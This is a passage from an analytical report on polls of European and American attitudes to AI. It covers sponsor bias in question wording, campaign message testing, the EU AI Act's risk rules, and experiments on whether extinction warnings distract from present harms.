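| Seismic Foundation | June 2025 | About 2,000 in each of five countries | 57% concerned about jobs |
| CeSIA | OpinionWay, spring 2026 | France | 42% want a sharp slowdown or a pause |
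| Google | Ipsos, September–October 2025 | About 1,000 in each of 21 countries | 58% put innovation before regulation |
| Bitkom | Bitkom Research, October 2026 | 1,006 people in Germany | 49% fear AI could wipe out humanity |

### How a sponsor can shape a result

A sponsor first chooses the subject. The first 17 questions in Google's survey cover people's knowledge of AI, their use of and trust in it, and who will benefit, but none mentions extinction, loss of control or a pause. ControlAI's published results include nothing on AI's benefits. In ControlAI's 2023 poll, 86% supported banning deepfakes, and its press release gives that figure first as evidence of a consensus on regulating AI. Hardly anyone defends deepfakes, so the figure is weak evidence of support for more disputed measures.

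The sponsor also decides what respondents learn before they answer. In an experiment at the University of Zurich, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that reading about AI as an existential threat made people more worried about it, but no less alert to present harms. Pollsters who begin with expert warnings will therefore probably find more fear than those who don't. The description of a policy can also affect answers. ControlAI's 2025 poll compared "the current unregulated approach" with a government-supervised framework "designed to prevent potential dangers". If YouGov used those words in its question, it made the first option sound negligent and presented the second as a solution. ControlAI's results page doesn't give the question wording, so readers can't check it there.

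Earlier questions can affect later answers by bringing some considerations to mind. Respondents to Google's poll chose between regulation and innovation after rating AI's impact on matters such as learning and the treatment of disease, and after judging whether eight groups, including students and disabled people, would benefit from it. Many probably had medical uses in mind by then. Asking a random half of respondents the regulation question first would have shown how much the order mattered.

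Leaving out a popular answer can produce a majority for a less popular one. The *AI attitudes report February 2026* (2026) covers an Australian campaign poll by the Minderoo Foundation, a charity, in which a balanced approach to AI regulation was the most popular option. When the pollster removed that option and left only minimal and strict rules, 69% chose strict rules, including some people who had preferred the balanced approach.

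The labels on an answer scale also affect a poll's results. Google asked how much confidence people had in technology companies to oversee AI's development in the public interest. In the United Kingdom, 29% had total confidence or a lot, 36% had "some", and 35% had not much or none. Depending on how the middle group is counted, Google could report that 65% of Britons had at least some confidence, or a critic could report that 71% had no more than some. In ControlAI's 2023 poll, between 78% and 83% of voters for each of the three main parties had little or no trust in technology chief executives. People may well trust executives less than companies, and the polls were two years apart, but much of the gap between 35% and about 80% probably comes from how the two polls labelled the middle of the scale.

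The sponsor chooses which results to release and which to put in the headline. In 2024 Public First surveyed British adults for ITIF, an American think tank that generally prefers innovation to new regulation. ITIF's press release, *Brits More Optimistic Than Not About AI, But Worried About Jobs* (2024), puts the optimism first. Center for Data Innovation (2024), apparently describing the same poll, reports that only 21% thought trying to create a superintelligence was a good idea and that 40% had not known this was a goal of leading AI companies. A campaign group could have written an alarming press release from the same answers.

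Seismic's press release is similarly selective. Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) announces that "the Public Is Ready to Mobilize" and that the public "is beginning to question" whether AI is a net positive, but a single survey can't show that opinion is changing. The claim about mobilising rests on five groups of respondents. Seismic's analysts used a statistical model to sort respondents into 20 groups by their answers to 15 questions, then picked five that were more worried about AI, or more exposed to it at work, and also more inclined to take civic action. These groups may help campaigners find supporters, but they can't represent the public, because Seismic selected them for their willingness to act. One of the five, the "Tech-Positive Urbanites", corresponds to 20.2 million people, or roughly 4% of adults in the five countries.

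Full tables let readers correct such impressions and catch mistakes. ControlAI's 2023 release, which links to the full results, dates the Brexit referendum to 2017 instead of 2016. It also reports that only 12% had "much or little trust" in technology executives, which is inconsistent with the party figures. But a sponsor can still withhold an entire poll if it dislikes the results.

### A worked example from Google's questionnaire

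Question 16 in Google's survey asked which of two aims was more important, "even if neither is exactly right". One was "Protecting industries that may be impacted by AI through AI regulation". The other was "Fostering advancements in science, medicine, and other fields through AI innovation".

Each option pairs a means with an aim. The sponsor presumably wants to compare the means, regulation and innovation. But innovation is paired with medical and scientific progress, which nearly everyone values, while regulation is paired with protecting industries. Neither option suits someone who wants rules to protect children, privacy or human survival, or someone who wants both innovation and regulation. Ipsos's results for Europe also show no "don't know".

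YouGov's seven-country survey, which contrasted effective regulation with free development, took place in the same weeks and included five of the same countries. As before, the ranges run from the lowest to the highest values consistent with YouGov's published results.

| Country | Google: regulation | Google: innovation | YouGov: regulation | YouGov: free development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 37% | 63% | 59% | 19% |
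| Spain | 46% | 54% | 73% | 16% |
| France | 35% | 65% | 59–73% | 11–19% |
| Italy | 48% | 52% | 59–73% | 11–19% |
| Poland | 33% | 67% | 59–73% | 11–19% |

Regulation beat innovation in all five countries in YouGov's survey and lost to it in all five in Google's, although Italy's result in Google's survey was within the margin of error of a tie. The lack of a "don't know" option in Google's survey can't explain the reversal. In Germany, 22% were undecided in YouGov's survey. If all of them had chosen innovation, its share would have risen from 19% to 41%, still 22 points below Google's result. Unless the two samples were very different, more than a fifth of Germans would favour regulation when asked by YouGov and innovation when asked by Ipsos.

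A person can, without contradiction, want effective rules on AI and care more about new medicines than about sheltering an industry from competition. Google's figures are good evidence that Europeans value medical progress. They are misleading only when shortened to "most Europeans prefer innovation to regulation".

A campaign group could slant a question just as much the other way by asking, for example, whether it is more important to protect children from harm through AI regulation or to raise technology companies' profits through AI innovation. More respondents would surely choose regulation. One way to spot such a question is to ask whether each side would accept the option meant to represent it.

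The next question in Google's survey, which asked whether technology companies were introducing AI responsibly or irresponsibly, passes this test more easily. In both the United Kingdom and Ireland, 53% of people chose "irresponsibly", as did 46% in Germany. Ipsos published these results along with the more flattering ones.

### Sponsored and unsponsored results compared

If sponsorship usually pushed results in the sponsor's favour, campaign polls would show more support for slowing AI than other polls, and industry polls would show more enthusiasm for AI. The table compares sponsored results with the closest available questions from media, academic and research organisations, or from a pollster's own surveys.

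| Subject | Sponsored poll | Other poll | Does the gap suit the sponsor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation comes first (Germany) | 37%, Google | 59%, YouGov | Yes |
| AI is good for healthcare (Germany) | 54%, Google | 61%, YouGov | No |
| Concern or risks outweigh the positives (UK, people with a view) | 55%, Google | 60%, King's College London | Yes |
| Slow or pause AI (UK) | 57%, ControlAI | 50.8%, Public First | Yes |
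| Slow sharply or pause (France) | 42%, CeSIA | 48.3%, Public First | No |
| A regulator for AI (UK) | 74%, ControlAI | 58%, NatCen; 89%, Ada Lovelace Institute | Unclear |

Three of the five gaps favor the sponsor, which is too few to show a consistent direction. Only the first gap is large, and the wording of Google's question is enough to explain it.

The healthcare result is the most surprising. In Google's survey, 54% of Germans thought AI was having a positive impact on how people identify and treat diseases, seven points fewer than the share who told YouGov in August 2025 that AI had been good for healthcare. YouGov also found that healthcare was one of the areas where people across nine countries were most positive about AI. Google could presumably have asked a question about healthcare that drew a more favourable response.

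The British gap on risks may be partly due to timing. King's College London reports that in Deltapoll's June 2026 survey of 2,055 UK adults, 52% thought AI had more risks than benefits and 34% thought the reverse. Among those who gave one of those two answers, 60% saw more risks. The same calculation with the October 2023 figures (48% and 38%) gives 56%, almost identical to the 55% of Google's British respondents who were mostly or entirely concerned about AI in autumn 2025.

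CeSIA campaigns on AI safety, but its poll found less support for slowing AI than the Public First poll published by a news outlet. One possible reason is that CeSIA offered answers between speeding AI up and slowing it sharply, while Public First's question was a forced choice. The warnings of September 2026, which came after CeSIA's poll, may also have raised Public First's figure.

Support for a British AI regulator varies widely even among polls other than ControlAI's. NatCen, a social research institute, found that 58% thought an independent regulator should ensure AI is used safely. TechRound reported that 89% supported an independent regulator with enforcement powers in polling for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that favours stronger oversight. NatCen's respondents seem to have been choosing who should be responsible, while the Ada Lovelace Institute's question apparently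 asked about a single proposal. ControlAI's figure, for making the government's AI Safety Institute a regulator, was 74%, between the other two.

ControlAI's respondents may also have been agreeing with regulation in general. In 2023 a majority supported each regulation the poll proposed, including a requirement for companies to register large training runs, the computations that produce new AI models. This requirement had 74% support, and 18% of respondents answered "don't know". ControlAI took it as a good sign that so many people gave an opinion on a technical question. More likely, many of them had never heard of a training run and supported registration because it sounded sensible.

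These six comparisons were chosen by hand, and each pair differs in wording or date, so they can't rule out a modest bias. They do show that knowing who paid for a poll is a poor substitute for reading the question. Discounting Bitkom's poll because industry paid for it, for example, would mean missing one of the most alarming German results.

### The dispute over message testing

Campaigners also use surveys called message tests to measure how persuasive a statement is, whether or not people already believe it. For example, the Existential Risk Observatory measured Dutch and American people's awareness of extinction risk before and after they saw news articles or videos about it (*Paper Summary*).

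Critics see this as manipulation. According to the technology newsletter Ben's Bites, the writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt objected that the Observatory and another group, the Campaign for AI Safety, adapted their messages to people's age, sex and politics. She said, for instance, that "dangerous AI" worked better with Republicans and "superintelligent AI" with Democrats.

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, made a similar argument in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*. He respects people who sincerely fear extinction, though he disagrees with them, but he objects to groups that survey the public to find "whatever messages will turn people against AI". He cites a large study by an unnamed British group in which the extinction argument largely failed, while warnings about AI in warfare and the environment did better. He expects campaigners to switch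 to those warnings, and fears that exaggerated concern will lead to bad laws. He compares this to nuclear power, arguing that oil companies spread fear of it for years and that the world burned more fossil fuel as a result, causing millions of early deaths from air pollution.

Seismic's message test gives Ng's criticism some support, but it can't be the study he cites, because it took place in the United States and included no environmental message. On 20 and 21 October 2025, 1,063 Americans judged 18 messages covering six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, they saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. Jobs and children ranked highest, and existential risk ranked last.

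Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigners should emphasise everyday harms to create public demand for measures against AI risks, which they take to include catastrophic ones. They also recommend using the availability heuristic, people's tendency to judge how common something is by how easily an example comes to mind. Their example is the suicide of a teenager who had confided in a chatbot. They acknowledge that such stories can make these deaths seem more common than they are, but still consider them useful for raising public interest in AI policy. This is close to what Ng objects to, because campaigners would knowingly benefit from a mistaken impression.

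Campaigners can reply that people can't demand protection from a danger they have never heard of. Andrea Miotti, who founded ControlAI, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that there was a "massive awareness gap with the public". ControlAI's YouTube channel had received just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while one video the group paid another creator to make had 1.6 million. Public-health campaigns and advertisers, including those promoting AI, routinely test which messages reach people. Seismic also published its test, so anyone can criticise it.

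This is a good defence of testing different ways to explain the same danger. It is weaker when a group worries mainly about extinction but talks about jobs because jobs are more persuasive. Seismic could answer that it considers both dangers real and that the same regulation might reduce both. That would be reasonable for regulation that does reduce both, but a rule that protects call-centre workers may do nothing to keep a superintelligence under control.

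Ng's description fits some groups better than others. ControlAI still campaigns on superintelligence and extinction, the theme that performed worst in Seismic's test. A group that only wanted the most effective way to frighten people would probably have switched to another theme.

Neither side should treat a message test as a measure of public opinion. Respondents compared messages only with each other, so one theme had to come last even if people found all six convincing. Each theme had only three messages, and a single unpopular one noticeably lowered the average for mental health. According to the paper's abstract, existential risk was the weakest theme "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it ranks fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. The test also took place 11 months before Coxon's warning, so the low score for extinction may be out of date.

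## What Europeans fear when extinction is one harm among many

Most European surveys on AI ask about fake videos, personal data, democracy or jobs, and EU law concentrates on similar harms. Large majorities of Europeans worry about some of these harms. But few of the surveys seem to ask about extinction or loss of control as well, so most can't show whether people fear fake videos more than losing control of AI.

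### How the AI Act treats different harms

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024 to protect health, safety, democracy, the rule of law and the rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Most of the Act regulates particular uses of AI. It bans a few practices, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, manipulating people in ways that seriously harm them and, in most cases, inferring employees' emotions at work. It allows other uses that it classes as high-risk, such as sorting job applications, marking exams, assessing credit and helping to decide asylum claims. A company that sells software for these uses must check its data for bias, keep technical records and make sure a person can oversee and stop the system. Public bodies must also assess how most high-risk systems would affect people's fundamental rights before using them.

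Under these rules, obligations depend more on how a system is used than on how powerful it is. The same language model brings few obligations when used to suggest recipes and many when used to rank job applicants. This approach suits a harm like discrimination, which arises when someone uses a system to make decisions about people. It suits loss of control less well, because a very capable model might be dangerous whatever its owner intended to use it for, perhaps even before anyone sold it.

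The Act therefore has separate rules for general-purpose models, with extra duties for those that pose "systemic risk". It presumes a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers must test these models, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour, then reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. The Act's preamble mentions models that copy themselves and models that fail to follow human intent, but not human extinction.

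The European Commission's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, is more explicit. It explains how developers can meet these duties, and its safety chapter names four risks they should always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The code lists deception and self-replication among the possible sources of loss of control. Developers that sign must decide in advance how much risk is acceptable and hold back or withdraw any model that exceeds that level. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed, but Meta refused. The code is much less restrictive than a pause, because each company sets its own level and can keep developing any model that stays below it.

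The EU's rules do cover loss of control, but only in a part that applies to a handful of companies. The rules on high-risk uses affect far more people, but Sacchi and Buzzelli note that the AI Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed several of the duties for high-risk systems.

### Fakes, personal data and democracy

In the Eurobarometer survey of autumn 2025, 68% of more than 26,000 respondents across the EU were very concerned about fake content made with AI, according to Evangelical Focus' *7 in 10 Europeans ‘highly worried’ about disinformation and fake AI-created content* (2026). Similar shares were worried about disinformation (69%), hate speech (68%), the protection of personal data online (68%) and threats to freedom of expression (67%).

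Five very different problems drew almost the same level of concern. Many respondents may have given similar answers to every item to express a general unease about life online. If so, the 68% is weak evidence of concern about AI in particular, and a question about AI escaping human control might also have drawn a high figure. Respondents rated each problem separately, so adding that question would not necessarily have reduced their concern about the others. The article reports no question about AI escaping human control or about extinction.

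There were larger differences within countries. Only 41% of Danes were very concerned about freedom of expression, for example, but fake AI content was their greatest worry. Fake AI content is also an exception to Evangelical Focus's conclusion that people in northern Europe seem less afraid of what happens online. It worried 73% of people in both the Netherlands and Finland, five points above the EU average.

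The public broadcaster ARD asked Germans to rate three risks of AI in spring 2026 for its regular survey, the ARD-DeutschlandTrend. The polling institute Infratest questioned 1,316 eligible voters, and dts Nachrichtenagentur gives the full results:

| Risk | Very great | Great | Less great | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-made photos or videos of individuals, such as deepfakes | 53% | 38% | 4% | 2% |
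| Telling real news from false | 47% | 43% | 6% | 1% |
| Job losses | 17% | 47% | 29% | 4% |

The first column shows a low figure for job losses, but 64% of Germans considered them at least a great risk, compared with 91% for deepfakes. Neither figure is comparable to the 55–65% who saw at least a moderate risk of extinction in the six-country poll. Deepfakes already exist, so people who call them a "great risk" probably mean that they are common or do serious damage. For extinction, which hasn't happened, the phrase mainly means that people think it is likely. A person could give deepfakes the higher rating and still consider extinction much worse.

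Fear of deepfakes didn't necessarily make people hostile to AI either. In the same survey, 38% expected AI to improve life in the coming years and 45% expected it to make life worse. At least 29% of respondents, or about three-quarters of the optimists, must therefore have expected an improvement while also seeing a great risk from deepfakes.

In September 2026 the polling institute Forsa asked Germans about democracy for the broadcasters RTL and ntv. Of the respondents, 81% saw a very or fairly great danger that people would misuse AI and thereby threaten democracy, while 16% saw the danger as small. The question was about misuse, so it concerned what people do with AI that they control. A larger share, 89%, were very worried or worried that they would no longer be able to tell AI-generated or manipulated images, videos and news from real ones.

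Among 18- to 29-year-olds, the figure for fakes was 97%. In Bitkom's October survey, however, people under 30 were much less likely to fear extinction than those aged 65 and over. Young Germans would therefore seem more afraid of AI than their elders in a poll that asked only about fakes, but less afraid in one that asked only about extinction. Young people may well see more AI-made videos on their phones, though that can't explain every difference between the generations. Older respondents also worried more about the danger to democracy, which 84% of those over 45 called great, compared with 74% of younger adults.

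### Jobs and how AI divides the gains

When pollsters ask how AI affects different parts of life, people usually rate its effect on jobs among the worst. YouGov found in August 2025 that people in nine countries, six of them European, were typically most negative about AI's effect on jobs, the news media and older people. Majorities in most of these countries expected AI to destroy more jobs than it created.

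A larger survey the following spring gave a similar result. Pew Research Center's *Concerns about AI are especially widespread in high-income countries* (2026) reports that a median of 55% of people across 18 high-income countries, ten of them European, expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years. A median of 35% expected it to widen the gap between rich and poor. Interviewing in Europe ended by 13 May, so that summer's hacking incidents and Coxon's warning could not have affected the answers.

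Pew Research Center's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (2026) reports that in France and Sweden, adults under 35 were more likely to expect job losses than people aged 50 and over. French women were also more likely to expect them than French men, by ten points. Income may matter as well. In the German ARD survey, people with lower incomes were more critical of AI, and Trippenbach and colleagues found the same across the five countries in the Seismic Foundation's survey. They suggest that people who feel the economic system works against them see AI as part of that system. This would help explain why worries about jobs so often come with distrust of technology companies, but a correlation with income can't establish that people see AI this way.

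People seem to worry less about their own work than about jobs in general. In Forsa's September survey, 20% of working Germans were worried or very worried that AI would take over a substantial part of their present tasks within five years, and 36% were not worried at all. The gap between this 20% and the 64% of the ARD's respondents who saw a great risk of job losses is partly due to differences between the surveys. Forsa asked about losing tasks rather than jobs, and many of the ARD's respondents had retired. IE University asked a broader question, and almost half of its respondents in ten European countries feared that AI could threaten their employment or income.

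The study by Sacchi and Buzzelli does the most to separate the reasons for these worries. It covers 24,493 people in 11 countries, nine of them European, including Italy, Poland and all four large Nordic countries. The fieldwork is dated to spring 2024 in one part of the article and 2024–2025 in another, both well before the warnings of September 2026. Respondents said how strictly they wanted governments to regulate workplace AI under different scenarios for jobs and profits. Demand for strict rules was highest when jobs were lost without extra profit, and it fell when new jobs were also created.

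People on the left wanted stricter rules than people on the right, but the scenarios changed answers across the political spectrum. Voters for radical-right parties reacted as much as other voters, even though some of them are lukewarm about regulation when a question mentions governments or worldwide rules, as AfD voters were in Germany.

Sacchi and Buzzelli interpret the results as concern about how AI's gains and losses are distributed. This explains part of the pattern, but not why demand for rules was highest when nobody gained. If people mainly objected to unfairness, they should have wanted the strictest rules when firms grew richer by dismissing workers. Respondents may have been weighing total benefits against total harms, and counting profits as a benefit because profitable firms invest and pay taxes. Both explanations fit the drop in demand for rules when new jobs appeared.

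Support for strict rules among people who fear job losses could therefore fade if AI created enough new jobs, but those jobs would give people who want rules because they fear extinction no reason to worry less about it.

### Surveys that leave room for loss of control

Public First's June 2026 survey is one of the few that let respondents express both kinds of worry. It covered more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including France, Germany, Poland and the United Kingdom. GZERO Media reported that just over a third named AI development as a top concern, putting it ahead of immigration, energy security and geopolitical rivalry. The most common fears about AI included job losses, misuse by bad actors and loss of human control over advanced systems, and many respondents described scenarios in which AI "takes control".

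This suggests that loss of control can rank alongside jobs and misuse when a survey lists it as an option. But news reports give no percentages for the individual fears and no separate figure for Europeans. "AI development" is also a broad concern, and some people who chose it may have been thinking about foreign technology, since The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* reports that clear majorities in 11 of the 15 countries thought China was ahead of the United States in AI capability. More than three-quarters of respondents said it was important to keep their data in their own country, so the concern about personal data seen in EU surveys was strong here too.

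In open interviews, people can mention quite different fears in the same answer. When YouGov interviewed UK residents about AI without a fixed list of harms, 32% raised misuse and other harms, and 26% raised ethics, fairness or effects on society. One man worried that a criminal could imitate a child's voice to alarm a parent, then added that he was concerned about "the potential loss of control". A single answer can't show how common this is, but a questionnaire with a fixed list would have recorded his two worries separately or left one out.

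Many Europeans also dislike handing control to AI in ordinary life. In IE University's survey, 77% opposed using AI in their children's education, 81% wouldn't trust it with their personal finances, and 90% preferred an imperfect human boss to a flawless AI. Fear of mistakes can't explain the last answer, so respondents apparently want a person in charge even when a machine would do the job better. This preference resembles the AI Act's requirement for human oversight and might make people more receptive to warnings about loss of control, but it doesn't mean they expect machines to seize power.

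The table compares what these surveys asked about, using only the questions that published reports describe. Some questionnaires may have included others.

| Survey | Area | A main result | Extinction or loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurobarometer, autumn 2025 | 27 EU countries | 68% very concerned about AI fakes | Not reported |
| ARD-DeutschlandTrend, spring 2026 | Germany | 53% see a very great risk from deepfakes | Not reported |
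| Pew Research Center, spring 2026 | 18 high-income countries | Median of 55% expect fewer jobs | Not reported |
| Sacchi and Buzzelli, from spring 2024 | 11 countries | Demand for rules depends on jobs | Not reported |
| Public First, June 2026 | 15 countries | Just over a third put AI among their top concerns | Loss of control among the main fears |
| Forsa, September 2026 | Germany | 81% see a great danger to democracy | Not reported |
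| Bitkom, October 2026 | Germany | 80% see a danger from AI in the wrong hands | 49% fear extinction |

Bitkom's results show that many Germans fear both everyday harms and extinction. The two shares in the table add up to 129%, so at least 29% must have agreed with both statements, or about six in ten of those who feared extinction. The first four surveys and Forsa's don't show that Europeans care about everyday harms instead of extinction. Social Europe's article on Mandate's survey comes close to drawing that conclusion when it argues that people don't "await the apocalypse with folded arms" but use AI, see its benefits and demand rules. A person can do all of those things and still see a moderate risk of extinction.

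### Whether extinction stories distract from present harms

Some critics think that fear of extinction competes for attention with fear of AI's present harms. In June 2023 an editorial in the journal *Nature*, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes at length, urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". These critics worry that people who read about extinction will lose interest in biased software or fake news, which would also suit companies that sell AI systems.

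Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments between February and June 2024. They randomly assigned 10,800 participants to four groups. One group saw five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity, another saw headlines about its present harms, a third saw headlines about its benefits, and a control group saw none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were and how much impact they would have.

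The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the ratings compared with the control group. The adjusted P-value is the probability of a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of tests. Researchers usually take values below 0.05 as evidence of an effect.

| Rating | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing a catastrophe | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
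| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability of causing present harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

Concern about present harms did not fall consistently, and in the first study it rose. In the second study, people shown the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The third study, which had more participants, did not reproduce this fall. Its estimate has a margin of error of about ±0.3 points, which makes a fall of more than about 0.2 points unlikely.

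The second study, whose result differed from the others, was the only one with European participants. They were 1,500 people in the United Kingdom, 14% of the total, and nobody in the EU took part. The article doesn't give their results separately. The British may have reacted differently, but the study's design could also explain the result, because its participants rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind, while those in the third study rated all of them. Chance can also produce an odd result when researchers run many tests.

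The rating scales also made it easy for people to express worry about both extinction and present harms, because someone could rate extinction 9 out of 10 without lowering their rating for fake news. Participants considered extinction less likely than present harms but rated its impact about the same. This is odd if they took the scale literally, since few things could have more impact than the end of humanity. In a stricter test, people would divide a limited budget or a few minutes of a politician's time between the dangers, which is closer to the limits newspapers and ministries face every day.

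*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of describing AI as if it were human, accepts the experiments as evidence against the idea that talk of extinction distracts individuals from other harms. But it argues that they leave open whether such talk affects funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites a competing argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* argues instead that worries about AI generally reinforce each other and that people should presume claims of distraction are false.

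The EU's record gives the critics little support. The AI Act covers both discrimination and loss of control. The EU postponed rules on high-risk uses in 2026, after years in which, as Sacchi and Buzzelli describe, Western policymakers had argued for lighter rules to raise productivity, speed up research and gain military advantage. Concern about competitiveness seems a likelier cause of the delay than concern about extinction. One law is too little evidence to prove the critics wrong, though, and regulators with few staff could still neglect one danger while they deal with another.

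German polls show no large drop in worry about fakes when warnings of extinction filled the news in September. In the spring, 90% saw a great or very great risk in the difficulty of telling real news from false. In September, 89% were worried or very worried about telling real content from fake. The questions differed and both figures were close to the maximum, so a small shift could have gone unnoticed.

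### Whether warnings of extinction make people act

Trippenbach and colleagues argued in November 2025 that warnings of extinction fail to make people act on their fear, for three psychological reasons. People defend themselves against reminders of death by avoiding or rejecting the message. They underestimate exponential growth, so a forecast of AI that rapidly improves itself sounds unrealistic. They also engage less with dangers unconnected to their own lives.

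The paper cites internet searches as evidence. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after the open letters of 2023 and the British safety summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on teenagers who had killed themselves after confiding in chatbots. In the Seismic Foundation's survey two months earlier, 69% of parents in the five countries said they would worry about their child forming a romantic relationship with an AI. The public ranked AI itself low among important problems, below war, climate change and unemployment.

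The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi count against the first psychological reason. If people rejected messages about death, the extinction headlines should have had no effect or made participants more sceptical. Instead, the headlines made participants think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe. The wider argument could still hold, because people can believe a warning and do nothing about it. Hoes and Gilardi also asked participants about signing a petition, which would be closer to action, but the published analysis concentrates on beliefs.

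The paper also has to explain why warnings about nuclear war succeeded. It cites *The Day After*, a 1983 American film about a nuclear attack, as a warning that moved both the public and policy. Its explanation is that people in 1983 had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and many remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. On that reasoning, warnings about AI might become more effective once people have a real event to picture. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 may have begun to provide one, although nobody died and most people would struggle to describe what happened.

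Some later evidence does suggest a change. AI ranked fairly high among people's concerns in Public First's June 2026 survey, a year after it had ranked low in the Seismic Foundation's. But Public First asked people in 15 countries about the next five years, while the Seismic Foundation asked people in five countries about important problems, so the rise could be smaller than it looks. In Opinium's September poll, some Britons also said that the warnings had made them use AI less. If that is true of even half of them, the warnings have changed some people's daily habits, which the paper's account would not predict.

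Using a chatbot less is easier than joining a protest or changing one's vote, and none of these European surveys measured protest or voting before and after the warnings. Campaigners who talk about jobs instead may gather support more easily, but Sacchi and Buzzelli's scenarios suggest they could lose some of it as soon as AI begins to create new work.

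## How European answers compare with American ones

A gap between European and American figures shows a difference of opinion only if both publics answered the same question at about the same time. Otherwise, the wording can easily matter more than the country. In Germany, two differently worded questions about pausing AI got answers 19 points apart in the same week, while the highest and lowest countries in the six-country poll were less than six points apart.

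### The surveys that allow a comparison

In at least four surveys, Americans and people in several European countries answered the same questions. The table lists the surveys in order of how well they support a comparison.

| Survey | Interviews | Americans | European countries | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public First for POLITICO | 13–15 September 2026, online | 2,064 | UK, France, Spain, Germany | Took place days after alarming news |
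| YouGov | August 2025, online | 1,128 | Britain, Denmark, France, Germany, Italy, Spain | Predates the events of 2026 |
| Pew Research Center | January–June 2025 | 5,023 | Ten countries | Americans answered later and by another method |
| Mandate | 2026 | Part of a total of nearly 14,000 | UK and seven others | Exact wording and dates unclear |

Pew's survey is third despite its size because it polled Europeans and Americans differently. According to *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025), interviewers telephoned people in the European countries between January and April, while members of Pew's own panel in the United States answered online or by telephone in June. Results from English-speaking countries suggest that the method may matter. The share who were more concerned than excited about AI was 50% in the United States and 49% in Australia, where Pew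 also used an online panel, but 45% in Canada and 39% in the United Kingdom, where it used the telephone. Four countries are too few to separate the effect of the method from real differences between countries.

Mandate's results come from an opinion article in Social Europe, which gives neither the exact questions nor the interview dates.

### How people feel about AI in general

In YouGov's survey, 37% of Spaniards felt positive about AI and 21% felt negative. Among Americans and Britons, about 25% felt positive and 38–39% felt negative. In the four English-speaking countries (Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States), 31–36% expected AI's drawbacks to outweigh its benefits, compared with 14–27% in the five continental European countries. The American figure, 36%, was nine points above the highest continental figure, a gap about twice the margin of error.

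Britain was as negative as the United States, so opinion divides more by language than by which side of the Atlantic a country is on. An average for "Europe" therefore depends on whether it includes Britain.

The largest differences concerned jobs. Subtracting negative from positive answers about AI's effect on job security gives −56 in Britain and −46 in the United States, but +6 in Italy and +10 in Spain. Yet at least 45% of people in every country, including Italy and Spain, expected AI to destroy more jobs than it created. The job security question covered AI's effect so far, and many people who expected losses may not have seen any yet.

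Mandate's 2026 survey found a similar grouping. Half of Americans and 46% of Britons thought AI was already having a negative effect on society, compared with an average of 35% in the seven continental countries. That average may hide large differences between countries. In August 2025, 44% of Americans told YouGov (2025) that AI had been bad for American society. In YouGov's seven-country survey a few weeks later, 44% of the French also thought AI's effect on society was negative. On this measure, France looks more like the United States than like Spain, although the wording may not have matched exactly and fewer Americans (24%) than French people (31%) saw a positive effect.

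Italy's answers are harder to reconcile with a transatlantic divide. The figures below come from Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2025). The first three columns show how people felt about the increased use of AI in daily life.

| Country | More concerned | Equally concerned and excited | More excited | Heard or read a lot about AI | Trust own country to regulate AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
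| United States | 50% | 38% | 10% | 47% | 44% |
| Italy | 50% | 37% | 12% | 45% | 37% |
| Greece | 47% | 39% | 10% | 34% | 22% |
| United Kingdom | 39% | 46% | 13% | 41% | 57% |
| Spain | 39% | 38% | 19% | 30% | 55% |
| Poland | 37% | 42% | 15% | 34% | 53% |
| France | 35% | 49% | 15% | 52% | 47% |
| Netherlands | 34% | 48% | 16% | 46% | 68% |
| Hungary | 33% | 47% | 18% | 38% | 56% |
| Sweden | 31% | 45% | 22% | 46% | 55% |
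| Germany | 29% | 53% | 17% | 51% | 70% |

Italians were as concerned as Americans, and Greeks were nearly as concerned. Concern was 21 points lower in Germany than in Italy or the United States. Yet in YouGov's survey a few months later, more Italians expected benefits to outweigh risks (36%) than the reverse (22%).

One possible reason is that Pew's telephone interviewers could reach Italians who are rarely online, while YouGov's panel could not. Poushter and colleagues found that people who use the internet almost constantly are more likely to be mainly excited about AI, so an online sample may overstate the public's optimism. The questions also differed. Someone can expect AI to do more good than harm and still feel concerned about having more of it in daily life.

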